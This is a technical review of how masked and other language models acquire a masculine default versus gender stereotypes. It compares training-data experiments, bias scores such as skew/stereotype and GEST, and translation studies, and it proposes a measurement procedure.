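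If *he* was three times as common as *she*, replacing it with *she* in the last 7% of the training text lowers the overall ratio only to 2.3. Given the size of the effect, recent text seems to influence the model more than its share of the training text would suggest, much as fine-tuning shifted GPT-2's frequency vector towards the new text.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change to the training text of two OLMo 2 models, with one and seven billion parameters. They repeated a short early stretch of training and swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned jobs for which the model had shown a stereotype. In one set of runs they made the pronouns feminine where the job was stereotypically male, and in another they made them masculine where the job was stereotypically female.

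They then asked the models which of two people a pronoun referred to, and compared accuracy when the pronoun fitted the stereotype with accuracy when it didn't. The accuracy gap shrank in both models and for both kinds of job. This test can detect only stereotyping, because the pronoun is given and the model chooses between two jobs.

The two sets of runs moved the overall pronoun counts in opposite directions, yet both reduced the gap. A change in overall counts therefore cannot explain the result, which is good evidence that pronouns appearing alongside jobs cause the stereotype. The evidence is weaker for the larger model, which was tested on only 29 items for male jobs and 18 for female jobs.

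However, the swaps probably did change the base rates, because they affected 0.4% to 0.7% of all tokens, and *he* and *she* together make up only about 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's training text. Equal numbers of swaps in both directions in the same run would have kept the totals nearly constant.

It is uncertain whether these results carry over to masked models. The encoders from *Seq vs Seq* would be suitable for testing this, but nobody has repeated either pronoun experiment on them.

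### Counterfactual augmentation in masked models

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small BERT-like models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which male terms made up 2.07% of the text and female terms 1.03%. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) enlarged the corpus by about 59%. For comparison, they trained another model on a corpus enlarged by duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences. They compared all models over the same 140,000 training steps, so the models with larger corpora did not get extra training.

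CDA clearly reduced the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, with similar results across four random seeds. Random duplication reduced the models' language performance about as much as CDA did but lowered the bias score only slightly, so duplication alone does not explain the benefit of CDA. But random duplication leaves both base rates and associations roughly unchanged, so the comparison cannot show whether CDA lowers the score by changing base rates or by changing associations.

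The scores cannot separate them either, because neither benchmark measures a masculine default. The combined score also fell when Trhlik and colleagues deleted toxic and hateful sentences without deliberately balancing the genders. Deleting the same number of other sentences had less effect.

Hossain and colleagues continued training DistilBERT and two sizes of BERT. They collected about 3,200 news sentences containing *he* or *she* and one of 60 job titles, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained the models on both versions for 200 passes. They also measured bias in RoBERTa and ALBERT but did not try to reduce it, because these models' vocabularies split many of the job titles into pieces.

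Their score averages the log-odds for each job over 51 sentence frames, drops the sign, and then averages over the jobs:

score = mean over jobs of | mean over sentences of log₂ ( P(he) / P(she) ) |

Both biases affect the score, so the score alone cannot show how much each contributes. For the corpus in the table, it would be 1.77 with the original text, 1.24 with equal base rates, 1.58 with equal associations and zero with CDA.

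The score for *he* and *she* fell from 1.27 to 0.08 in BERT-base and from 1.98 to 0.15 in BERT-large. In BERT-base, the more likely pronoun went from typically 2.4 times as likely as the other to 1.06 times as likely. A score this close to zero means that both biases nearly disappeared, at least for these sentences. The training text contained the same 60 job titles as the test, so the result may not hold in other contexts.

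Before the extra training, stereotyping probably affected the score more than the masculine default did. Hossain and colleagues report that masculine words had an average probability of about 75–85% with jobs such as *engineer*, and feminine words had one of about 70–80% with jobs such as *nurse*. The two groups were almost equally far from 50%, in opposite directions.

CDA has been less reliable in other languages. *Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two multilingual masked models, mBERT and XLM-R, using Wikipedia text, and tested the models on machine translations of CrowS-Pairs. The table shows how far each gender score is from 50.

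| Model | German | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 8.48 | 2.50 | 4.26 | 3.58 | 4.71 |
| mBERT, single-language CDA | 12.73 | 0.83 | 22.81 | 3.49 | 9.97 |
| mBERT, multilingual CDA | 10.61 | 2.71 | 3.78 | 2.31 | 4.85 |
| XLM-R | 7.35 | 8.33 | 8.60 | 3.56 | 6.96 |
| XLM-R, single-language CDA | 1.37 | 4.17 | 0.26 | 6.98 | 3.20 |
| XLM-R, multilingual CDA | 6.31 | 3.96 | 3.34 | 5.33 | 4.73 |

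Many of these differences could be due to chance. Most of the Chinese scores in the paper are multiples of 0.83, which suggests about 120 sentence pairs. With so few pairs, a model with no preference would score an average of 3.6 points above or below 50. Liang and colleagues also used only one random seed.

The Spanish score of 22.81 is too large to be chance. Swaps that left articles and adjectives with the wrong gender may have damaged the training text, but this doesn't fully explain the score, because XLM-R scored only 0.26 in Spanish after the same treatment.

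Liang and colleagues describe CrowS-Pairs as comparing the probabilities of masked key words. If they scored it that way, the results reflect both base rates and associations. Their best averages on this test, 2.24 for mBERT and 2.02 for XLM-R, came from combining multilingual CDA with prompts that suppress biased predictions. The prompts do not change the training text, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of changing it.

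### Balanced film reviews and deduplicated text

In experiments from 2022, researchers fine-tuned BERT and similar models, seven in total, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They trained the models on the original reviews, on reviews without gendered words, and on a balanced mixture. They then swapped the gendered words in 25,000 test reviews and checked whether the predicted sentiment changed.

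Balancing only the pronouns brought the average difference closer to zero in five of the seven models, and removing them did so in three. In BERT-base, masculine versions scored 0.0008 higher on average than feminine versions after training on the original reviews, 0.0020 higher after removal, and almost the same after balancing.

This measure can detect an association between gender and sentiment, but not a masculine default, because the classifier never predicts a gendered word. For the same reason, a higher frequency of masculine pronouns in the reviews does not directly raise the score of *he*, although it would in a model that learns to fill blanks.

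Deduplication changes the training text without selecting sentences by gender. Belem and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the Pile with versions trained on a deduplicated copy and found no consistent effect on gender preferences. Deduplication removed about a third of the text, but the base rate hardly changed unless the duplicates had a different ratio of *he* to *she* from the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence against the frequency explanation.

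### Varying frequency alone

No pretraining study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the frequency of gendered words while keeping their associations fixed. The closest experiment is in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), for which Schröder, Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 330 times on simple sentences about 258 occupations, masking only the pronouns.

For each run, every occupation's share of masculine pronouns was drawn from a normal distribution. The mean ranged from 25% to 75%, which changed how common masculine pronouns were overall. The standard deviation, which was varied separately, ranged from 10 to 35 percentage points and changed how much the occupations differed. The experiment used 66 combinations of mean and standard deviation, with five runs of each.

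This design could show how the masculine default depends on frequency, but Schröder and colleagues built it to test bias scores based on cosine similarity. They do not report how each model's average preference for masculine pronouns changed with the mean. To check that a model had learned its training data, they correlated its predictions for the occupations with the shares in the text. This correlation would be the same if every prediction shifted by the same amount, so it does not test the default.

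The design also does not hold associations entirely constant. Raising the mean masculine share from 50% to 75% strengthens the stereotype in log-odds, even though the standard deviation is unchanged. Two occupations with masculine shares of 40% and 60% differ by 0.81 in log-odds, but if both shares rise by 25 points, to 65% and 85%, the difference grows to 1.12.

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) used a cleaner design to study a different question, subject–verb agreement. It pretrained several BERT models to isolate the effects of absolute and relative verb frequency. The results suggest that BERT generally applies the agreement rule but has difficulty overcoming "strong training priors".

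The same approach would be feasible for gendered words, since Trhlik and colleagues needed just over 30 GPU-hours per model, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Three models would be enough for a first test: one trained on the original text, one on text with feminine sentences repeated, and one on text with random sentences repeated. Male terms are about twice as common as female ones in Trhlik and colleagues' corpus. If the ratio for *he* and *she* is similar, then under the frequency explanation, repeating the feminine sentences should lower the default by about 0.70 in log-odds and leave the stereotype unchanged.

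## How to score the masculine default and stereotyping separately

Many scores in the training experiments mix the masculine default with stereotyping, so a lower score could come from a reduction in either. An evaluation needs a separate score for each.

### An example with four sentences

Suppose that a model's log-odds for *he* over *she* are 1.9 and 1.5 in two male-stereotyped sentences, and 0.1 and −0.3 in two female-stereotyped ones. If M is the average for the male-stereotyped sentences and F the average for the female-stereotyped ones, the two scores are

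default = ( M + F ) / 2

stereotype = M − F

Here M is 1.7 and F is −0.1, so the default is 0.8 and the stereotype difference is 1.8. The odds of *he* are therefore about six times as high in the male-stereotyped sentences as in the female-stereotyped ones.

Many benchmarks instead report how often the model favours the stereotypical pronoun. The table shows how adding the same constant to all four log-odds affects each score.

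| Constant added | Log-odds | Default | Stereotype difference | Stereotypical choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.1, 0.7, −0.7, −1.1 | 0 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.9, 1.5, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2.7, 2.3, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 50% |

The stereotyping is the same in every row, but the percentage falls from 100 to 50 as the default rises. A benchmark would report the model in the last row as unbiased, because its strong preference for *he* hides its stereotypes. Removing the default from the original model would raise its score from 75% to 100% and make it look more stereotyped.

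The formula averages each group of sentences first because the groups may differ in size. With three male-stereotyped sentences at 1.7 and one female-stereotyped sentence at −0.1, a plain average of all four would give a default of 1.25 instead of 0.8.

### Skew and stereotype in masked models

*Stereotype and Skew* (2021), by de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, was an early attempt to separate the two biases. They hid the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and recorded whether each model favoured *he* or *she*. They compared these choices with "pro" labels, which treat the stereotypical pronoun as correct, and "anti" labels, which treat the opposite pronoun as correct. For each pronoun, they computed an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's choices of that pronoun that were correct with the share of the correct cases that it found.

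skew = ½ ( |F1(he, pro) − F1(she, pro)| + |F1(he, anti) − F1(she, anti)| )

stereotype = ½ ( |F1(he, pro) − F1(he, anti)| + |F1(she, pro) − F1(she, anti)| )

| Model | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 61.2 | 1.3 |
| BERT-large | 45.6 | 21.6 |
| BERT | 43.8 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24.0 | 26.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 23.5 | 31.4 |
| RoBERTa | 9.2 | 32.8 |

The skew is masculine in every model except the smaller RoBERTa, where it is feminine. Models with more skew tend to show less stereotyping, and de Vassimon Manela and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the two.

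The scoring itself produces part of this trade-off. If half the labels are *he*, a model that always chooses *he* has an F1 of 66.7 for *he* and zero for *she*, which gives a skew of 66.7 and a stereotype score of zero. DistilBERT comes close to this. Its stereotype score of 1.3 shows that job titles rarely changed its choice, but they may still have changed its log-odds a lot.

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues also appear to have switched the two scores for their fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned BERT on text with a gender-swapped copy of each example, and report that skew fell to 0.1 while stereotype was 49.8. But the F1 scores in the same table (64.7 and 64.5 for *he*, 14.8 and 14.8 for *she*) give a skew of 49.8 and a stereotype score of 0.1. By this calculation, the model had almost no stereotyping but a strong masculine default. Its skew was still lower than the 57.2, calculated the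 same way, for a model fine-tuned without the copies.

One version of prior correction raised RoBERTa's skew from 9.2 to 46.6 and changed its direction from feminine to masculine, so a poor estimate of the prior can create a masculine default. For tests based on cosine similarity, *The SAME score* (2022) offers separate scores for skew and stereotype, and proves that each score is sensitive to its own type of bias and not to the other.

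### GEST and its two rates

GEST is a larger test that covers more than jobs. In *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) worked with gender researchers to define seven stereotypes about women and nine about men. Five professional translators then wrote example sentences, and 3,565 remained after checking. Each is a first-person statement that is gender-neutral in English but reveals the speaker's gender in Slovak.

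The first experiment used four translation systems and nine Slavic languages. For each stereotype, the masculine rate is the share of translations that use a masculine form. With p_m as the average rate for the male stereotypes and p_f as the average for the female ones, the two scores are

global masculine rate: f_m = ( p_m + p_f ) / 2

stereotype rate: f_s = p_m − p_f

On average, p_m was 0.86 and p_f was 0.70, so f_m was 0.78 and f_s was 0.16. Systems with a lower masculine rate tended to have a higher stereotype rate. Many systems lay close to the line between one that always uses the masculine and one that always follows the stereotype.

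This trade-off is also partly arithmetic. Because p_m cannot exceed 1, f_s cannot exceed 2 × (1 − f_m), and the line marks this limit. A system with an f_m of 0.9 cannot have an f_s above 0.2, however strong its stereotypes are. Pikuliak and colleagues therefore advise comparing stereotype rates mainly between systems with similar masculine rates.

### GEST in masked models

For English language models, GEST puts each sentence in quotation marks and hides the speaker, as in "___ said: I am emotional". Two of the four templates compare *he* with *she*, and two compare *man* with *woman*. The score for a sentence is the probability of the masculine word divided by that of the feminine word. Pikuliak and colleagues take the geometric mean of these ratios for each stereotype, then average the stereotypes in the same way to get q_m for the male ones and q_f for the female ones. The stereotype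 rate is

g_s = q_m / q_f

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so log g_s is the stereotype difference M − F. GEST also defines a masculine rate for each stereotype here, but not a global rate. The matching masculine default would be (log q_m + log q_f) / 2.

All 11 masked models had a g_s above 1, so they all followed the stereotypes to some extent. The average q_m was 1.14 and the average q_f was 1.00, which gives a stereotype difference of about 0.13 in log-odds and a default of about 0.07. Across the models, g_s correlated at 0.95 with a similar score from WinoBias, so the ranking of models doesn't depend much on which test is used.

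A default of 0.07 is far below the 0.60 expected from the counts of *he* and *she* in BERT's training text. This is weak evidence against a simple frequency explanation, because half of the templates use *man* and *woman*, the models had different training texts, and statements about feelings, looks and friends may favour female speakers overall.

Pikuliak and colleagues warn that a ratio above 1 does not show that a model prefers the masculine gender. The ratio leaves out the base rates of the two words and all other gendered words. Suppose a model gives *he* a probability of 0.30 and *she* 0.20, but gives other masculine words a total of 0.10 and other feminine words 0.25. The ratio of *he* to *she* is 1.5, yet feminine words total 0.45 and masculine words only 0.40. The ratio still measures a default for this pair of words, but not for masculine words in general.

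The results depend heavily on which pair of words is compared. For sentences about the stereotype that men are sexual, one of the masked models made *he* 1.59 times as likely as *she* before the quotation and 1.99 times as likely after it. For *man* and *woman*, the ratios were only 1.01 and 1.08.

In the Slavic languages, the test compares the masculine and feminine forms of a word inside the sentence. mBERT, which was trained only on Wikipedia, shows a strong masculine default with little sign of stereotyping. In Polish, it rated masculine forms 3.7 times as likely as feminine ones in sentences expressing the stereotype that men are tough and 3.0 times as likely for the stereotype that men are strong, but 4.1 times as likely for the stereotype that women are social. In XLM-R base, the ratio was 1.2 for both male stereotypes. Wikipedia's many biographies of men could explain the difference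 between the models, but Pikuliak and colleagues did not count the word forms in either model's training text.

### Probabilities, ratios and log-odds

Some pairs of scores don't separate the two biases. The table compares two invented models that have the same stereotype difference of 2 in log-odds but masculine defaults of 0 and 2. The middle columns give the probability of the masculine word when it and the feminine word are the only candidates.

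| Default | Male-stereotyped | Female-stereotyped | Difference | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 7.4 |

Only the ratio of odds, which GEST uses for language models, is the same for both models. The other two measures make the model with the larger masculine default look less stereotyped.

*EuroGEST* changed this part of the method by converting each comparison to a rate between 0 and 1, then dividing the average rate for male stereotypes by the average for female ones. The result therefore depends on the masculine default, which differs between languages. This effect is probably small, because *EuroGEST* averages log-probabilities over all the tokens in a sentence, which keeps most rates close to 0.5.

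*EuroGEST* also estimates a baseline by averaging the rates for seven male and seven female stereotypes. If the baseline is 0.60 and sentences about women being neat have a rate of 0.45, they lean feminine by 0.15. This is a sensible way to centre the scores, but the baseline is neutral only if the two sets of stereotypes are equally strong.

### A default that does not follow each word's frequency

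If word frequency causes the default, the default should be larger for pairs in which the masculine word is much more common. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model may instead learn a general preference for masculine forms. The study examined models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. These models were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count the masculine and feminine forms of every word.

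For an average word in the test, the masculine form made up 68–71% of occurrences. When the main model, a Transformer, chose a feminine form, that form was the less common one in the training data 86–92% of the time. Conti and colleagues conclude that the model did not simply copy the frequencies of individual words.

That percentage is hard to interpret by itself because the feminine form is less common for most words. It is better to compare how often the model chose the feminine form when it was more common with how often it did so when it was not. The table shows both rates, calculated from the paper's counts.

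| Language | Feminine chosen where it is more common | Feminine chosen where it is less common |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 24 of 46 (52%) | 173 of 394 (44%) |
| French | 22 of 38 (58%) | 130 of 317 (41%) |
| Italian | 12 of 25 (48%) | 140 of 332 (42%) |

The frequency of the individual word seems to have had a modest effect. The model's input also included the speaker's voice, which is probably the main reason it often produced a less common form.

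To remove the voice, Conti and colleagues replaced the model's representation of the audio with zeros. The Transformer then gave masculine forms an average of 74–81% of the two forms' combined probability, more than their share of the training data. The Conformer, a second type of model, gave them 63–64%, slightly less than their share. The same training data can therefore produce defaults of different sizes. The most direct test of the frequency explanation would be to compare the probabilities without audio with the counts for each word, but the paper compares only the averages.

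### Wording, word pairs and statistical tests

Results from a single wording are unreliable. *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models* (Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya, 2022) reworded the first 100 examples in CrowS-Pairs without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "bad at saving money" with "bad at pinching pennies". This gave 383 sentence pairs, including 109 about gender. The paper then checked whether a model favoured the same group in every version of an example.

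For the gender examples, all four versions of an example agreed 71% of the time in DistilBERT and 67% in BERT, but only 43% in RoBERTa and MPNet and 38% in ALBERT. Random choices would all agree about 12% of the time, so the scores contain some signal. However, most differences in log-likelihood were between −0.25 and 0.25, small enough for a change of wording to reverse them. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya suggest treating differences in this range as near ties.

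A model can also respond to the topic of a sentence instead of its meaning. GEST contains 166 male-stereotyped sentences with words such as *family* and *kids*. These sentences had an average masculine-to-feminine ratio of 0.98 in the English masked models, slightly lower than the 1.00 for female-stereotyped sentences.

Shrestha and colleagues allow for such variation with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an overall effect while letting results vary between templates and between trait words:

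score ~ gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait word)

The score is the prior-corrected log-probability of a gendered word, with more natural sentences weighted more heavily. The template had a large effect. For words about emotional stability, BERT-large favoured men by 2.50 with templates such as "my father is a cautious person", but by 0.28 with templates that contained the word *personality*. The choice of gendered words also mattered, since with all the templates the result was 1.01 for 94 word pairs and 0.28 for seven common pairs.

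The gender term in this regression measures an average lean over one set of traits, so it mixes the default with stereotyping. For example, RoBERTa-large favoured women by 1.00 for words about serenity. In an additional test, Shrestha and colleagues added words with the opposite meaning and reversed the sign of the new words' scores. If the model had associated women with serenity, the opposites should have leaned male and the combined score should have stayed near 1.00. Instead it fell to 0.08, which implies that the opposites leaned female by roughly 0.84, if both sets had equal weight. Most of the original lean was therefore a feminine default for this set of sentences, not a stereotype about serenity.

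Shrestha and colleagues offer a different explanation, that sentences with negative traits are more common. That may affect the size of the scores, but a constant lean towards women is enough to explain why they cancel out. For words about resourcefulness, the lean fell only from 0.75 to 0.40, so some association with the trait remained.

They also count a significant difference as bias only if gender explains at least 1% of the variation in scores. This share depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons, so adding more varied templates could stop the same gender difference from counting as bias. A confidence interval for the difference in log-odds avoids this problem.

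### A procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a masked model:

1. Choose at least 40 concepts, half stereotyped as male and half as female. Write about five versions of a sentence for each, and include some with the opposite meaning. Avoid other clues to gender.
2. Choose a dozen or more pairs of gendered words that fit the same blank, including some in which the feminine word is more common. Use words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary.
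3. Calculate the log-odds for every sentence and word pair. Average the versions of each concept, then calculate the default and the stereotype difference for each word pair and for all pairs together.
4. Estimate the uncertainty of both scores by repeatedly drawing concepts and word pairs at random, with replacement, and recalculating. Keep all versions of a concept together.
5. Compare the default for each word pair with the pair's frequencies in the model's own training text, counted in the grammatical role of the blank.

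Step 4 keeps the versions together because they are not independent. If the log-odds for different versions of the same concept have a correlation of 0.8, then 200 sentences about 40 concepts contain about as much information as 48 independent sentences. Treating all 200 as independent would make the error look half as large as it is.

A mixed-effects model can replace the random draws if it includes a term for stereotyping:

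log-odds = default + stereotype × c + (effects of concept, wording and word pair) + error

Here c is ½ for male-stereotyped sentences and −½ for female-stereotyped ones. The regression then estimates both scores at once, with a confidence interval for each. Including the sentences with opposite meanings requires a separate term, because negating a stereotype may not reverse its effect.

For step 5, a straight line can separate the effect of frequency from a general preference for masculine words:

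default for a pair = a + b × log ( masculine count / feminine count )

If word frequency alone explains the default, and the other words in the sentences have no overall association with gender, a should be 0 and b should be 1. The default should then be negative where the feminine word is more common. A general masculine preference that does not depend on word frequency would give a positive a and a b close to 0, which is roughly the pattern that Conti and colleagues suggest.

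For example, the counts in BERT's training text predict a default of 0.60 for *he* and *she* and −0.59 for *husband* and *wife*. If the measured defaults were 0.90 and −0.30, b would be about 1 and a about 0.30. Frequency would then account for two thirds of the default for *he*, and some other masculine preference would account for the rest. Two pairs are enough to fit a line but not to test it, since *husband* and *wife* differ from pronouns in meaning and grammar as well as frequency.

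A good fit would show only a correlation. But if the default stayed masculine even for pairs in which the feminine word is more common, that would be strong evidence that frequency is not the only cause.

### Is a frequency-driven default a bias?

Researchers who agree on these measurements may still disagree about what to call them. Shrestha and colleagues note that computer scientists view unequal ratings as bias, whereas psychologists may just record a difference. The literature contains at least three positions on what to call the part of the masculine default that comes from word frequency.

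Kaneko and Bollegala's 2021 paper treats word frequency as a source of error, and *EuroGEST* subtracts a baseline for a similar reason. Both approaches make sense for measuring stereotypes, because a preference for *he* in every sentence is not evidence of a stereotype about nurses or engineers. But an evaluation that reports only what remains after the subtraction would give a perfect score to a model that always chooses *he*.

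A second position is that a model should reproduce the word frequencies in its training text. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues cite a 2017 argument that only harmful consequences distinguish unwanted bias from the rules and structure of language. A model that ignored those frequencies would also predict text less accurately.

A model can match its training text without matching the world. The share of masculine pronouns in Wikipedia reflects whom its editors write about, not the share of men in the population. A program that uses the model's predictions can also exaggerate the ratio in the text. If *he* is 1.83 times as common as *she* and the context is neutral, an accurate model gives *he* 65% of their combined probability, but a program that always picks the more likely pronoun would write *he* every time.

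Others regard the default as a harm in itself. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues argue that a model that assigns only male pronouns to jobs is still "heavily biased", even though it is not stereotyping. Pikuliak and colleagues say that both behaviours can cause problems for users, and that other systems can learn them from translated text. Conti and colleagues point out that women have to correct translations that refer to them as men, and that masculine defaults make other genders less visible.

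The strongest evidence of harm comes from sentences that state the person's gender. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Llama2 translated the job title with the correct gender for 80.8% of the men but only 23.3% of the women, although a pronoun in the English sentence showed the person's gender. These errors can't be excused on the grounds that the model accurately reflects its training text, because it failed to use information in the sentence.

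The same study shows why an evaluation should also test whether a model uses such information. Accuracy for women rose from 22.6% with TowerBase to 52.0% with TowerInstruct, a version trained to follow instructions, while accuracy for men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%. TowerInstruct also translated both the *he* and *she* versions correctly in 36.7% of sentence pairs, up from 12.3%, so it was making better use of the pronoun. The separate accuracies for women and men were not enough to show this, because a weaker masculine default alone could have raised one and lowered the other.

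Klein and colleagues explain that historically masculine Dutch job titles increasingly serve as neutral ones, especially in the Netherlands, while feminine forms remain more accepted in Flanders. Using the generic title for a woman may therefore be correct in local usage. Representing her as a man after the sentence has called her *she* is harder to justify.

Much of this disagreement is about purpose. The same masculine default can be a nuisance when measuring stereotypes, an accurate summary of a corpus, and a source of errors in translation. The argument that it does harm is less direct for a masked model that only ranks search results, because the model never outputs a pronoun. The default matters there only if it changes which documents rank highly, which the log-odds of *he* and *she* do not measure.
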